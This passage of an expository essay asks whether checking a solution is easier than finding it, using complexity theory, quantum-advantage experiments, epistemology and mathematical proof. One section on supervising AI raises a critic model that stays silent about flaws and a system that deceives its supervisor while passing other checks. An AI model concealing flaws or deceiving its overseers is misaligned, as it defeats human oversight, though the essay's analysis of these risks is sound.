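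Interactive proofs exist for problems well beyond NP. Arora and Barak (2007) mention the theorem IP = PSPACE in *Computational Complexity*. It states that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include all of coNP, so a supplier could in principle convince somebody that 7,825 has no valid colouring without sending a long proof. In the standard protocol, though, the supplier has to compute sums over all possible colourings, which seems to be a far larger task than the one the solver performed.

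### Reading only a few bits

Arora and Barak describe a written version of the railway test. The supplier prepares a table in advance with an answer for every map the checker might draw, and the checker looks up one entry. For fifty stations the table would need 2¹²²⁵ entries, so nobody could write it. But spot-checking a prepared proof also works for proofs of ordinary size.

An ordinary certificate is badly suited to spot checks. Suppose a dishonest supplier takes a valid colouring up to 7,824, adds a colour for 7,825, and presents the result as valid. Only seven triples contain 7,825, and the supplier can choose a colour for it that spoils at most three of them, whatever colours the other numbers have. There are 9,472 triples up to 7,825, so a checker who picks one at random has less than one chance in three thousand of finding an error.

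The *PCP theorem*, short for "probabilistically checkable proofs", shows that certificates for every problem in NP can be written in a format that one can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is (Dinur, 2007, *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*). The supplier rewrites the certificate so that any attempt to support a false claim contains errors in many places. A correct certificate always passes. If the claim is false, each check rejects the certificate with probability at least one half, whatever the supplier has written, so the probability that it passes k independent checks is at most 2^−k.

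The checker must still read the problem itself. She must also pick at random which bits of the certificate to read, and only after the supplier has fixed all of it, because a supplier who could predict her choices could make just those bits consistent. Rewriting the certificate makes it only modestly longer, as Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006) explain in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*.

The theorem also applies to formal proofs, including the 200-terabyte proof for 7,825. In principle, a supplier could convert that proof into the new format and let a checker sample a few bits of it. Only the checker would have less work, because the supplier would still have to find the original proof, store all of it, and convert it.

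## When is finding an answer easier than checking it?

Spot checks need a certificate, which some methods of finding an answer don't produce. One example starts with 1,000 points and a line between every two of them, 499,500 lines in all. The task is to colour each line red or blue so that no group of 20 points is *one-coloured*, meaning that all the lines within it are the same colour. This is a problem in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that become unavoidable once a structure is large enough. With six points, for example, every colouring contains a one-coloured group of three.

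An easy way to colour the lines is to toss a coin for each one, a method that Paul Erdős introduced in 1947. A group of 20 points contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 lines. They all come out red with probability 2^−190 and all blue with the same probability, so the group is one-coloured with probability 2^−189. There are C(1000, 20) ways of choosing 20 points from 1,000, or about 3.4 × 10⁴¹. The expected number of one-coloured groups is therefore

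C(1000, 20) × 2^−189 ≈ 4 × 10^−16.

This is an average over all the colourings the coins could produce. Each bad colouring contains at least one such group, so the probability of a bad colouring is at most the average, and the coins almost certainly produce a solution.

Checking the colouring one group at a time would take about 10²⁵ years, even at a billion groups a second. The calculation is a check on the method, not on this particular colouring, and it holds only if the coins are fair. Someone who receives the colouring from a stranger can't rely on it, because the stranger could have tossed the coins and then recoloured the 190 lines between 20 chosen points red.

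A better check builds up groups one point at a time and abandons a group as soon as it contains both colours. In a typical coin-toss colouring, it visits about 560 billion groups, which an ordinary computer can do within a day. So for 1,000 points, checking is slower than finding but feasible. With a million points and groups of 40, a computer can still make the half a trillion tosses, and the colouring fails with probability below 10^−42, but the better check would have to visit more than 10⁴⁶ groups.

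### Answers that nobody can confirm

For some problems, even unlimited computing time would not be enough to check an answer. Here, a string of a million 0s and 1s is *incompressible* if no program shorter than 999,980 bits prints it. A string of a million 0s is compressible, because a very short program prints it. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^999,980 programs that short, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a million of these strings is compressible, and a million coin tosses will almost certainly produce an incompressible one.

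Nobody can prove by the usual rules of mathematics that the resulting string is incompressible. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every sound system of proof has a limit L, and the system can never prove that a particular string's shortest program is longer than L bits. If it could, someone could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one showing that a particular string needs more than L bits, and prints that string. The program consists of a fixed part, which lists and checks proofs, and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write down. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits, yet it prints a string that was proved to need more. For ordinary set theory, the fixed part fits easily into a few hundred thousand bits, so the limit is well below 999,980.

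Almost every string is incompressible, so one picked at random is very likely to be a correct answer. A short program that prints a string proves that the string is compressible, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a string is incompressible.

It can also be easier to write a program with a given property than to check whether a program has it. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, since it can print one word and stop. But Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. Suppose a procedure could determine, for every program, whether it returns 0 on every input. Given any program P, we could write a new program that ignores its input, runs P and then returns 0. The new program returns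 0 on every input exactly when P halts, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

These theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program, but an inspector can still see that some programs halt, for instance because they have no loops. However, the inspector has to judge whatever programs she receives, while the author can keep to ones she understands. Even a program of a few lines can be hard to judge. One example runs the halving-and-tripling sequence from a given number until it reaches 1. To confirm that it halts for every starting number, the inspector would have to prove the Collatz conjecture.

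### Sampling with a quantum computer

Physicists have built a series of experiments around a task whose results are hard to check. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a string of 0s and 1s, which varies from run to run, and quantum theory gives the probability of each string. In *random circuit sampling*, a quantum computer runs a randomly chosen circuit and has to produce strings with the right probabilities. The experiments aim to demonstrate *quantum advantage*, though the strings themselves are useless. Quantum advantage means performing a computation that no existing classical (ordinary) computer can carry out.

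In 2019 a Google team ran such a circuit on 53 qubits. The machine needed 200 seconds for a job that, on the best estimate available, would take a classical computer 10,000 years, as Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. The team measured the quality of the strings with a *cross-entropy* score. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, explains how it works. For each string x that the machine produced, one computes the probability p(x) that a perfect machine would have given it. The score for n qubits is then

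χ = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x)) − 1.

Suppose there are two qubits, and the four possible strings have ideal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If a machine picks strings uniformly at random, the average ideal probability of its strings is 0.25, so its score is 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine produces the likelier strings more often, so its average is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, which gives a score of 0.46. For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1. The early experiments scored only between 0.0005 and 0.002 because the machines were so noisy, but with enough samples even a score that small is clearly different from 0.

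The team could not compute this score for its hardest circuits. According to Hangleiter, finding p(x) for one string takes roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations even with later methods, and the team deliberately chose circuits for which this calculation was infeasible. Counting how often each string came up would not have helped either, because there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible strings and even several million samples contain hardly any repeats. Instead, the team scored smaller circuits and simplified ones, and extrapolated from those scores.

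The extrapolation turned out to be right. As classical methods improved, other researchers computed the true score, and it agreed with the estimate within the margin of error. But the same improvements invalidated the 10,000-year claim, which had assumed one particular algorithm. Qiu and colleagues trace how the classical computing time fell to days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), then to hours, then to minutes.

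A classical computer can match a noisy machine's cross-entropy score of 0.001 with only about a thousandth of the work that perfect samples would take. Checking the score doesn't become easier in the same way, because it requires exact probabilities however poor the samples are. Hangleiter concludes that these experiments are often easier to simulate than to verify. Fast "spoofing" algorithms also reach scores of the same order as the experiments without coming close to the intended quantum state, so a good score can lead to a false acceptance.

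Later experiments have used up to 98 qubits, and classical computers have reproduced only the 2019 experiment from the main series. Hangleiter argues that the extrapolated scores, together with detailed measurements of the noise, establish quantum advantage by the ordinary standards of experimental physics. When he informally polled people in the field, fewer than half thought anyone had achieved it. His argument seems strong as evidence that the machines worked as physicists think they did, but it is weaker for a customer who receives only a list of strings and doesn't trust the sender.

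### Building the check into the experiment

Several groups have tried to make quantum computers' results easier to verify. In 2025 Google reported an experiment that measures a single quantity instead of producing samples, so another quantum computer could in future confirm the value. IBM (2026) announced on 30 July, with the University of Chicago, that it had achieved quantum advantage in a computation whose accuracy could be trusted.

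*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to put a lower bound on the *fidelity* of a quantum computation that the experimenters can't simulate. Fidelity is how closely the machine's final state matches the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenters start with a circuit made of Clifford gates, whose fidelity they can measure because a classical computer can simulate these gates efficiently. Extra qubits detect errors during the run, and the experimenters discard any run in which they find one. They then insert T gates, which can make the circuit hard to simulate, but only where these don't disturb the error detection. The circuit with T gates should then have almost the same fidelity as the one without, and Martiel and colleagues calculate how much it could lose, which gives them the lower bound.

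This certificate comes from measurements on the machine and assumptions about its noise, so nobody can check it from the strings alone. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* summarizes a different experiment, run by the company Algorithmiq, and refers to validating "the computation process rather than a classical answer", which is a fair description of the general approach.

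The certificate held up better than the claim of advantage. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan simulated the first circuit, which had 70 qubits and 468 T gates (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). They took 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs to compute the probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published for it, and the result was compatible with IBM's bound on the fidelity. Their method relied on the qubits being arranged in a line, so Martiel and colleagues moved to a ring of 64 qubits with 314 T gates and certified a fidelity of at least 0.349. In November, Qiu and colleagues used eight GPUs to produce samples for this circuit too, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908, in 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds for the quantum machine.

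Qiu and colleagues attribute their success partly to the check. A T gate can go only where a certain kind of error would escape detection, and good error detection leaves few such places, especially early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and late T gates add little computation to a classical simulation. In this design, making the result easier to verify also made it easier to produce without a quantum computer. Qiu and colleagues found counterexamples to this as a general rule, so a better design might avoid the problem.

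A classical computer can also set a cryptographic test that only a quantum computer could pass. *The NISQ Trap* (2026), a sceptical review of the field, points out that no demonstration of quantum advantage has used one. Hangleiter explains that these tests need about as many qubits and operations as factoring large numbers. A quantum computer that could do that would have little need for a special test, because it could factor a large number and anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors.

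### Does checking only seem easier?

In 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), questioned the common belief that checking is easier than finding. He argued that people who believe this are often thinking of P versus NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can show at most that checking is easier than finding for those problems, which is a much less impressive claim. His counterexample was producing a program that halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

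One reply was that the person checking doesn't have to accept every kind of candidate. Suppose a customer orders a heap of sand more than six inches tall. If the heap is 6.0000001 inches tall, she needs precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to check it, but she can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, an inspector who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Sometimes the supplier only has to include what she already knows to make checking easier. If she multiplied 89 by 97 and supplied 8,633 as "a product of two primes", she could include the primes so that the inspector doesn't have to search for them.

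The Ramsey problem is a good test of this reply, because someone who tossed coins has nothing more to hand over. But a mathematician could supply a different colouring, starting with two small patterns. The first is a pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals, in which no three points are joined entirely by lines of one colour. The second has 17 points, numbered 0 to 16 around a circle, with a line between every two points. A line is red if its ends are 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps apart and blue otherwise. No four of these points are joined entirely by lines of one colour, which one can confirm by checking all 2,380 groups of four.

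We now give each point of a larger set an address (a, b, c), where a and b are points of the second pattern and c is a point of the pentagon. To colour the line between two points, we find the first place where their addresses differ and use the colour of the line between those two values in their pattern. A one-coloured group can contain at most three values of a, at most three values of b for each of those, and at most two values of c for each pair, so it has at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 points. There are 17 × 17 × 5 = 1,445 addresses, so any 1,000 of them solve the original problem, and a person can follow the proof.

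Asking for a clearer answer works here, but it takes an idea that the coin-tosser didn't need. And for groups of 40, combining the same two patterns this way gives at most 7,225 points, while coin tosses work for a million. An inspector who insisted on colourings of this kind would reject nearly all the correct ones, and for large enough problems she would have none to accept.

Another commenter proposed separating the claim that doing something for every input is harder than doing it for one from the claim that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. Both are plausible, and the distinction explains much of the halting example, which compares writing one program with judging all of them. It doesn't fully explain the Ramsey example, where the inspector has only one colouring to judge but the condition covers every group of 20 points. A request for a program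 with no security holes has the same form.

Wentworth's main response was that the supplier might be an adversary, looking for candidates that seem fine but aren't. The defenders of checking answered that a second party can look for the flaw. A security hole in a program may be hard to find, but once someone points it out, it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, recommends supervising AI this way. If one model writes a whole code base and a second model points out possible bugs, a person can judge each report much more easily than she could have found the bug herself.

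This is a good way to reject bad work, since the second model only has to point to one flaw. It is less good for accepting work, because that requires knowing there are no flaws at all. If the second model reports nothing, the person can't tell whether it found nothing or kept quiet. Wentworth also noted that if some flaws were too hard to confirm even when pointed out, people would seldom recognise examples of them. The reply was that one can look for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how common they are. Counting such cases seems the right way to settle this part of the dispute, since neither side had done so.

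### Refrigerators, code and the supervision of AI

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements about AI with Paul Christiano to this question. Christiano, also an alignment researcher, had written in 2022 that checking an answer is much easier than finding one in virtually every field of research and development. Wentworth suspected that Christiano held a stronger view, that checking is generally easy. His own experience suggested otherwise. If he picked a random item in his house, such as the keyboard, chair or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he expected to find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice.

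In the discussion below the post, he argued that most real problems are outside NP. For example, he couldn't write down a condition that only the best refrigerator for him, judged by his long-term values, would meet. Even a proof that a refrigerator was the best would not help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. His other example was a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. Formal verification could in principle show that the code does what the customer wants, but specifying that in a formal language is often as much work as writing the code.

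One commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem outside NP, because it isn't yet a computational problem. That is correct. The buyer has no specification to check a refrigerator against, so more computing power would not help him. This problem of validation rather than verification is no less serious, but P versus NP has no bearing on it.

Others pointed out that "easier" doesn't mean "easy". One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* said that sitting in a chair to test its comfort is easier than making one. Wentworth replied that he had often developed a sore neck at a desk and only later worked out that the screen was badly placed. A quick check seldom covers every property that matters. This is a good reason to think that checking is hard, but it doesn't show that finding is easier, because someone who can't tell what is wrong with a chair is unlikely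 to design a better one.

The dispute matters to both sides because it affects a plan for supervising AI. As Wentworth describes it, Christiano expects people to hand over much of the work on alignment to AI systems. If judging this work is easier than doing it, people can benefit from systems more capable than themselves. If it isn't, Wentworth expects them to get work that, like his household goods, has important defects that aren't obvious. He gave the view he attributed to Christiano "approximately-zero probability", though he still saw a significant chance that handing over most of the work would succeed. Some commenters denied that Christiano held this view at all. Christiano didn't defend it there, and one commenter said Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government.

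Wentworth is right that success with NP problems tells us little about problems in general, and the coin-toss colouring supports him without relying on the halting problem. His opponents are right that this doesn't make delegation hopeless, because a supervisor can demand evidence with the work and refuse anything she can't follow. But checking can be easier than finding and still be too hard for her. If a design takes a thousand hours to produce and a hundred to check, a supervisor with ten hours can't check it. Wentworth's most important point is that it doesn't matter how easy a system's properties are to check on average. If safety depends on a single property that she can't check, such as whether the system is deceiving her, passing all the other checks doesn't make the system safe.

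## Can a problem be solved before anyone has verified the solution?

A design or a guess may be right even if nobody has time to check it. Suppose 24 people want a factor of 8,633, and each writes down a different one of the 24 primes below 93. One of them, Ruth, writes 89, which divides 8,633 whether or not she ever does the division, so in one sense the problem is solved. But the group has only produced the list of candidates that trial division starts from, and nobody would call that list a solution. It contains the right answer but doesn't identify it, and Ruth has no more reason to choose her number than the other 23 have to choose theirs.

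If a plumber tightens a nut at random and the leak stops, the tenant has a dry floor even if nobody ever finds out why. A number on a piece of paper has no such effect until someone relies on it, so it seems better to say that Ruth has the answer but hasn't yet solved the problem.

### What the guesser lacks

Philosophers usually say that a true belief also needs justification to count as knowledge. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014), a man called Max guesses that his racquet is in the closet and happens to be right. His belief is true, but he has no good reason for it, so he doesn't know where the racquet is.

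A check would give Max a reason, but a true belief held for a good reason can still fall short of knowledge. In one of the two cases in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Smith had good reasons for his true conclusion, but he was right by luck.

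The same thing can happen to someone who tests a solution. Suppose the plumber's tissue stays dry, but a neighbour has shut off the water to the whole building. The joint is sound, and she believes this because of a test that has always worked before. She still doesn't know it, because a check gives knowledge only when its result depends on the fact it is meant to test, and the tissue would have stayed dry even if the joint had been faulty.

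Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge always requires checking the particular answer. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, a view called *reliabilism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists perception and good reasoning among the reliable processes, and guesswork among the unreliable. On Goldman's view, Ruth's belief is unjustified. The person who coloured the lines between 1,000 points by tossing coins, however, can be justified in believing that her colouring works without inspecting it, because her method almost never fails.

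She could also explain why her method is reliable. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man, Norman, who could not do this. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief obviously unjustified, although reliabilism seems to imply that it is justified. There may be real people in a similar position. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want*, mentions autistic savants who quickly identify large primes although they can't do simple arithmetic, and nobody knows how they do it.

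Goldman later answered that people sort processes into approved and disapproved lists by their track records. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the disapproved list, so people call Norman's belief unjustified even when told that his power is reliable. Jack Lyons instead added a condition to reliabilism. To be justified, a belief that doesn't rest on other beliefs must come from a faculty that developed through learning and innate constraints, and Norman's power doesn't seem to have developed that way.

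The dispute matters less than it might seem for deciding whether a problem is solved. Suppose a savant has named 500 primes and other people have confirmed every one. Both sides can accept his next answer without a test, because the 500 confirmed answers are evidence that his method works. They disagree about his first answer, which he gave before anyone had tested him. The reliabilist can say that the savant already knew the number was prime, and may be right. But neither the savant nor anyone else yet had a reason to rely on his answer, and in that respect he was in no better position than Ruth.

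### Knowing that one knows

A stricter view is that the solver must also be able to tell that she knows. According to the *KK principle*, which Jaakko Hintikka defended in 1962, anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. The principle would exclude the savant, who has no idea whether his method is reliable. The plumber would have to know that her test was a good one as well as that the joint is sound. The principle also applies to this further knowledge, so the requirements have no obvious end.

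Hintikka meant an unusually strong kind of knowledge, based on evidence so good that no later inquiry could give a reason to abandon the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that he doubted scientists should want such knowledge, since it would make further inquiry pointless.

The main objection to the KK principle comes from Timothy Williamson. *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* (Cohen 2023) gives a simple version of it. Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight, looks at an unmarked clock that shows 12:17. He can see that the minute hand isn't at 0. He also knows that he can't distinguish neighbouring minutes by eye, so if he knows that the hand isn't at some minute, it can't be at the next one either. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows that the hand isn't at 0, so he can infer that it isn't at 1. He can repeat this reasoning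 for each minute until he rules out 17, where the hand actually is. Williamson concludes that people can know things without knowing that they know them.

Cohen replies that the fact about Magoo's eyesight applies only to what he knows by looking. Magoo worked out that the hand isn't at 1, so he can't use the fact a second time. This is a good answer to the clock argument, but the savant remains a problem for the principle, because someone can be right by a reliable process and have no way to discover that it is reliable. If that can be knowledge, then the plumber can know that the joint is sound without first checking that her test is reliable.

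### Winning at Hex without a strategy

Unlike Ruth, who has an answer but no reason to believe it, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a solution exists without having any way to produce it.

One example is Hex, a game that Piet Hein invented in 1942 and John Nash rediscovered at Princeton in 1948. Two players take turns placing stones on an equal-sided, diamond-shaped board of hexagons. One player tries to connect the top to the bottom, and the other the left to the right. Lagarias and Sleator note in *Who Wins Misère Hex?* that Martin Gardner credited Nash with observing that the first player can always win.

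The proof needs two facts. First, Hex can't end in a draw, because a full board always contains a winning chain for one of the players, which Silva (2007) proves by induction on board size. Second, one player therefore has a winning strategy. If the first player can't force a win, the second player can answer every move so that the first player still can't force one. Since the game must end and can't be a draw, the second player wins.

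Now suppose the second player has a winning strategy. The first player puts a stone anywhere, then follows that strategy as if she were the second player. If it calls for the hexagon where she already has her extra stone, she puts another stone anywhere. An extra stone can never hurt her, so she wins. But then both players can force a win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, so the first player must have one.

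This argument is called *strategy stealing*. Anyone can check it in a few minutes, but it doesn't show how the first player should play, or even where to put her first stone. People have found winning strategies for small boards, but nobody knows any for large ones.

*Checkers Is Solved*, a 2007 paper in *Science* by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, distinguishes three levels at which researchers consider a game solved. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if the result of perfect play is known but not a strategy for achieving it, as with Hex on large boards. It is *weakly solved* if a strategy from the starting position is also known. It is *strongly solved* if the result and a strategy are known for every position that can arise, as with noughts and crosses.

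Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers (draughts) and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported that the work had run on dozens of computers for 18 years. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved*, and a strong solution would have to cover them all. The team needed to examine only about 10¹⁴. A proof that White can avoid losing needs only one good reply to each of Black's moves, so White's other options don't need to be checked. Proving a draw also requires showing the same for Black.

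The result for checkers depends on strategies that a program worked out, so an error in them could undermine it, and Schaeffer posted the proof for others to verify. The result for Hex, by contrast, would stand even if every strategy anyone ever proposed turned out to be wrong. Hex is therefore solved if that means knowing which player should win, but not if it means knowing how to win, because the result provides no strategy to use or check.

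### A test that nobody can run

A proof can also show that a fast method exists without giving the method. One example involves networks of points joined by flexible lines in three-dimensional space. Some networks can be arranged so that none of their closed loops is knotted. Others, such as seven points with a line between every two, contain a knotted loop in every arrangement. The problem is to find a fast method for determining which kind a given network is.

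In a series of papers published from 1983 onwards, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that such a test exists. A *minor* of a network is what remains after deleting some points or lines and shrinking some of the other lines until their ends merge. If a network has an arrangement without knots, so do all its minors. Robertson and Seymour showed that for every property that minors inherit in this way, there is a finite list of forbidden networks, and a network has the property exactly when none of them is a minor of it. They also showed that, for any fixed network, a program can check whether it is a minor of a network with n points in at most a constant times n³ steps. Checking every network on the list is therefore a polynomial-time test.

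Nobody can run the complete test because the full list of forbidden networks is unknown. Researchers have found more than 200 of them, and the theorem guarantees that the list is finite but doesn't give its length. A program that checks for the known ones can reject some networks, but it can't confirm that a network has an arrangement without knots. If someone guessed the rest of the list correctly, she would have a fast test that never made a mistake, but like Ruth, she would have no reason to trust it. Finding a reason would be much harder for her than for Ruth, who needs only a single division, because she would have to prove that nothing is missing from the list.

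### Levin's universal search

For Hex and the knot test, nobody has the solution. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, found a method that anyone can write down, but nobody can determine how fast it runs. He stated the result in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* but, according to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), did not indicate there how the method worked.

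The problem of satisfiability, in which one looks for values that meet a list of conditions, is a convenient example. The search starts from a numbered list of all possible programs, most of which do nothing useful. It then works in stages, roughly as Sheffield (2023) describes in *the best algorithm ever*:

1. In stage 1, run program 1 for 2 steps.
2. In stage 2, run program 1 for 4 steps and program 2 for 2 steps.
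3. In stage 3, run program 1 for 8 steps, program 2 for 4 and program 3 for 2.
4. Continue in the same way, so that in stage i program k gets 2^(i−k+1) steps.

Whenever a program prints some values, the search tests them against the conditions and counts the test toward that program's steps. If the values meet all the conditions, the search returns them and stops. Otherwise it ignores them and continues. McCarthy's search similarly divided its time among candidate answers, but Levin's divides it among programs that might produce an answer.

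Suppose program k finds a solution in t steps, including the test. The search gives it enough time in the first stage i for which 2^(i−k+1) is at least t, and at that stage 2^(i−k+1) is at most 2t. All the stages up to and including that one take fewer than 2^(i+2) steps. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

2^(k+2) × t

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. The factor 2^(k+2) may be enormous, but it stays the same however long the list of conditions is.

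If P = NP, some program finds a solution to every solvable list in polynomial time. That program has a fixed number k, so Levin's search also takes polynomial time on those lists. In that case, people have had a polynomial-time method for finding the solutions since 1973. They can't show that it is fast, because doing so would also prove that P = NP.

The method would still be useless in practice. Like McCarthy's search, it runs forever if there is no solution, and its constant factor is far too large. Levin's own version improves on the simple one above by allocating time according to each program's length, but the factor is still exponential in that length, as Trevisan (2010) points out in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*. For a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the factor is around 10³⁰⁰. Trevisan adds that no universal search can reduce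 it to a polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP.

Levin's search does not need to check the programs it runs, because it tests each answer before returning it. It can safely return an answer from a program that is full of errors or that nobody has read. The search depends on that test, so it would not work for colouring the lines between a million points, where it has no feasible way to recognise a good colouring.

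If P = NP, Levin's search seems to be a real case of a problem being solved before anyone verified the solution. The problem is to write down a method that finds solutions in polynomial time, and Levin's search would be one. Unlike Ruth's guess, it wasn't picked from equally promising candidates, because it is proven to be fast if any method is. But researchers who ask for a fast method also want to know that it is fast and to be able to use it, and they can do neither with Levin's search.

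### Evidence that falls short of proof

Some tests leave a known, very small chance of error. The best-known example is the *Miller–Rabin test*, which checks whether a large number n is prime. The test is simplest when n is one less than a multiple of 4. In that case, it raises a random number b between 1 and n − 1 to the power (n − 1)/2 and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1 or n − 1. Any other remainder proves that n is composite, and b is then called a *witness*.

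For n = 91 the power is 45. 2⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 57, which makes 2 a witness, so 91 is composite. But 9⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 1, so 9 is not a witness. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 72 are witnesses and 18 are not. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that for every odd composite number at least three-quarters of the possible choices are witnesses (other odd numbers need a slightly longer version of the test). A composite number therefore passes k rounds with probability at most 4^−k.

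This is the probability that a composite number passes, which differs from the probability that a number that has passed is composite. About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime, so a random sample of 690,000 contains about 1,000 primes. If every composite number had as few witnesses as Rabin's theorem allows, about 670 composite numbers would pass five rounds along with the 1,000 primes, so about two in five of the numbers that passed would be composite. After twenty rounds, the chance that any composite number in the sample had passed would be less than one in a million.

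Mathematicians are happy to encrypt with numbers that have only passed a probabilistic test for primality, but they don't count the test as establishing that a number is prime. Fallis notes that a number that has only passed this test can't go on the list of the largest known primes. He quotes the mathematician David Harel, who joked that very probable answers will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but not for mathematical truth.

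Fallis argues that mathematicians have no good reason to refuse to accept probabilistic tests as proof, at least none that has to do with getting at the truth. Trial division counts as a proof, but for a large number it takes so many divisions that a mistake in the calculation is more likely than the Miller–Rabin test giving a wrong answer by chance. Errors in proofs can be corrected later, but the one in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem took eleven years to find, while someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can simply run more rounds. The test doesn't explain why a number is prime, but neither does trial division. Mathematicians might particularly want to avoid being wrong through bad luck, but Fallis can't see why that should matter if the total risk of being wrong is smaller.

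Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, answers with a comparison to lotteries. Suppose twenty rounds are enough to know that n is prime. A prime has no witnesses, so one could then deduce that any number not yet tried isn't a witness. Hamami thinks this is like knowing that a lottery ticket will lose because the odds are long, and most philosophers deny that anyone can know that. If he is right, the coin-tosser doesn't know that her colouring works either. His argument may be correct about the word "know", but it isn't a reason to trust the test less than a long calculation, which also leaves a small chance of error.

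Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts Fallis's points about reliability and looks for the difference in how mathematicians share results. He calls a proof *transferable* if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps. The proof may skip steps that experts can fill in, but it must not require them to trust the author. (A proof can be transferable in this sense and still be too long for one person to follow, which raises the separate matter of surveyability.)

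Someone who runs a Miller–Rabin primality test can't pass on her confidence in the result to a reader, even by publishing every calculation. Suppose she claims that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime and reports that it passed the test with the bases 9, 16, 22 and 29. A reader can confirm all four calculations. If she chose the bases at random, a composite number would have passed all four times with probability at most 1 in 256. But she could have searched for four bases with which 91 passes, and the reader couldn't tell. Taking the bases from a fixed public source, such as the digits of π, would not always help. If she can choose which number from a large set to call prime, she can look for a composite one that passes with those bases.

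Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that the reader doesn't need the author's numbers, because she can choose her own and run the test again. Readers of ordinary proofs also do some of the work themselves. If a proof relies on 3/10 being less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. Easwaran had anticipated the suggestion that readers repeat the test, and argued that this would give them new evidence for the conclusion, not the author's own argument.

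Jackson seems right that a reader with a computer and her own source of random numbers need not trust the author. If she wants to know whether the number is prime, it doesn't seem to matter that her evidence is new. Easwaran's distinction is more useful when a test is hard to repeat, since the reader of a transferable proof only has to read it. He also says that transferability is a virtue for a community but gives no advantage to a mathematician deciding on her own what to believe. Someone who has honestly run twenty rounds of the test can therefore be as confident as Fallis thinks she should be, even if a journal is entitled to ask for something else. Fallis (2013) later agreed that such collective aims matter but denied that they justify completely rejecting probabilistic evidence. Easwaran left open whether mathematicians should accept results that others can easily reproduce but can't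 confirm just by reading.

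## Must a person be able to follow the proof?

The four-colour theorem is the best-known result that others can reproduce but can't confirm just by reading. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours, provided each country is in one piece. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken answered it in 1976 with a proof that took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Their proof started an argument about whether a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a competent person can follow all of it.

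### A proof that people could follow

Alfred Kempe published an earlier proof of the four-color theorem in 1879. A person could follow it, but it was wrong, and it was accepted for eleven years. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains how the proof worked and where it failed.

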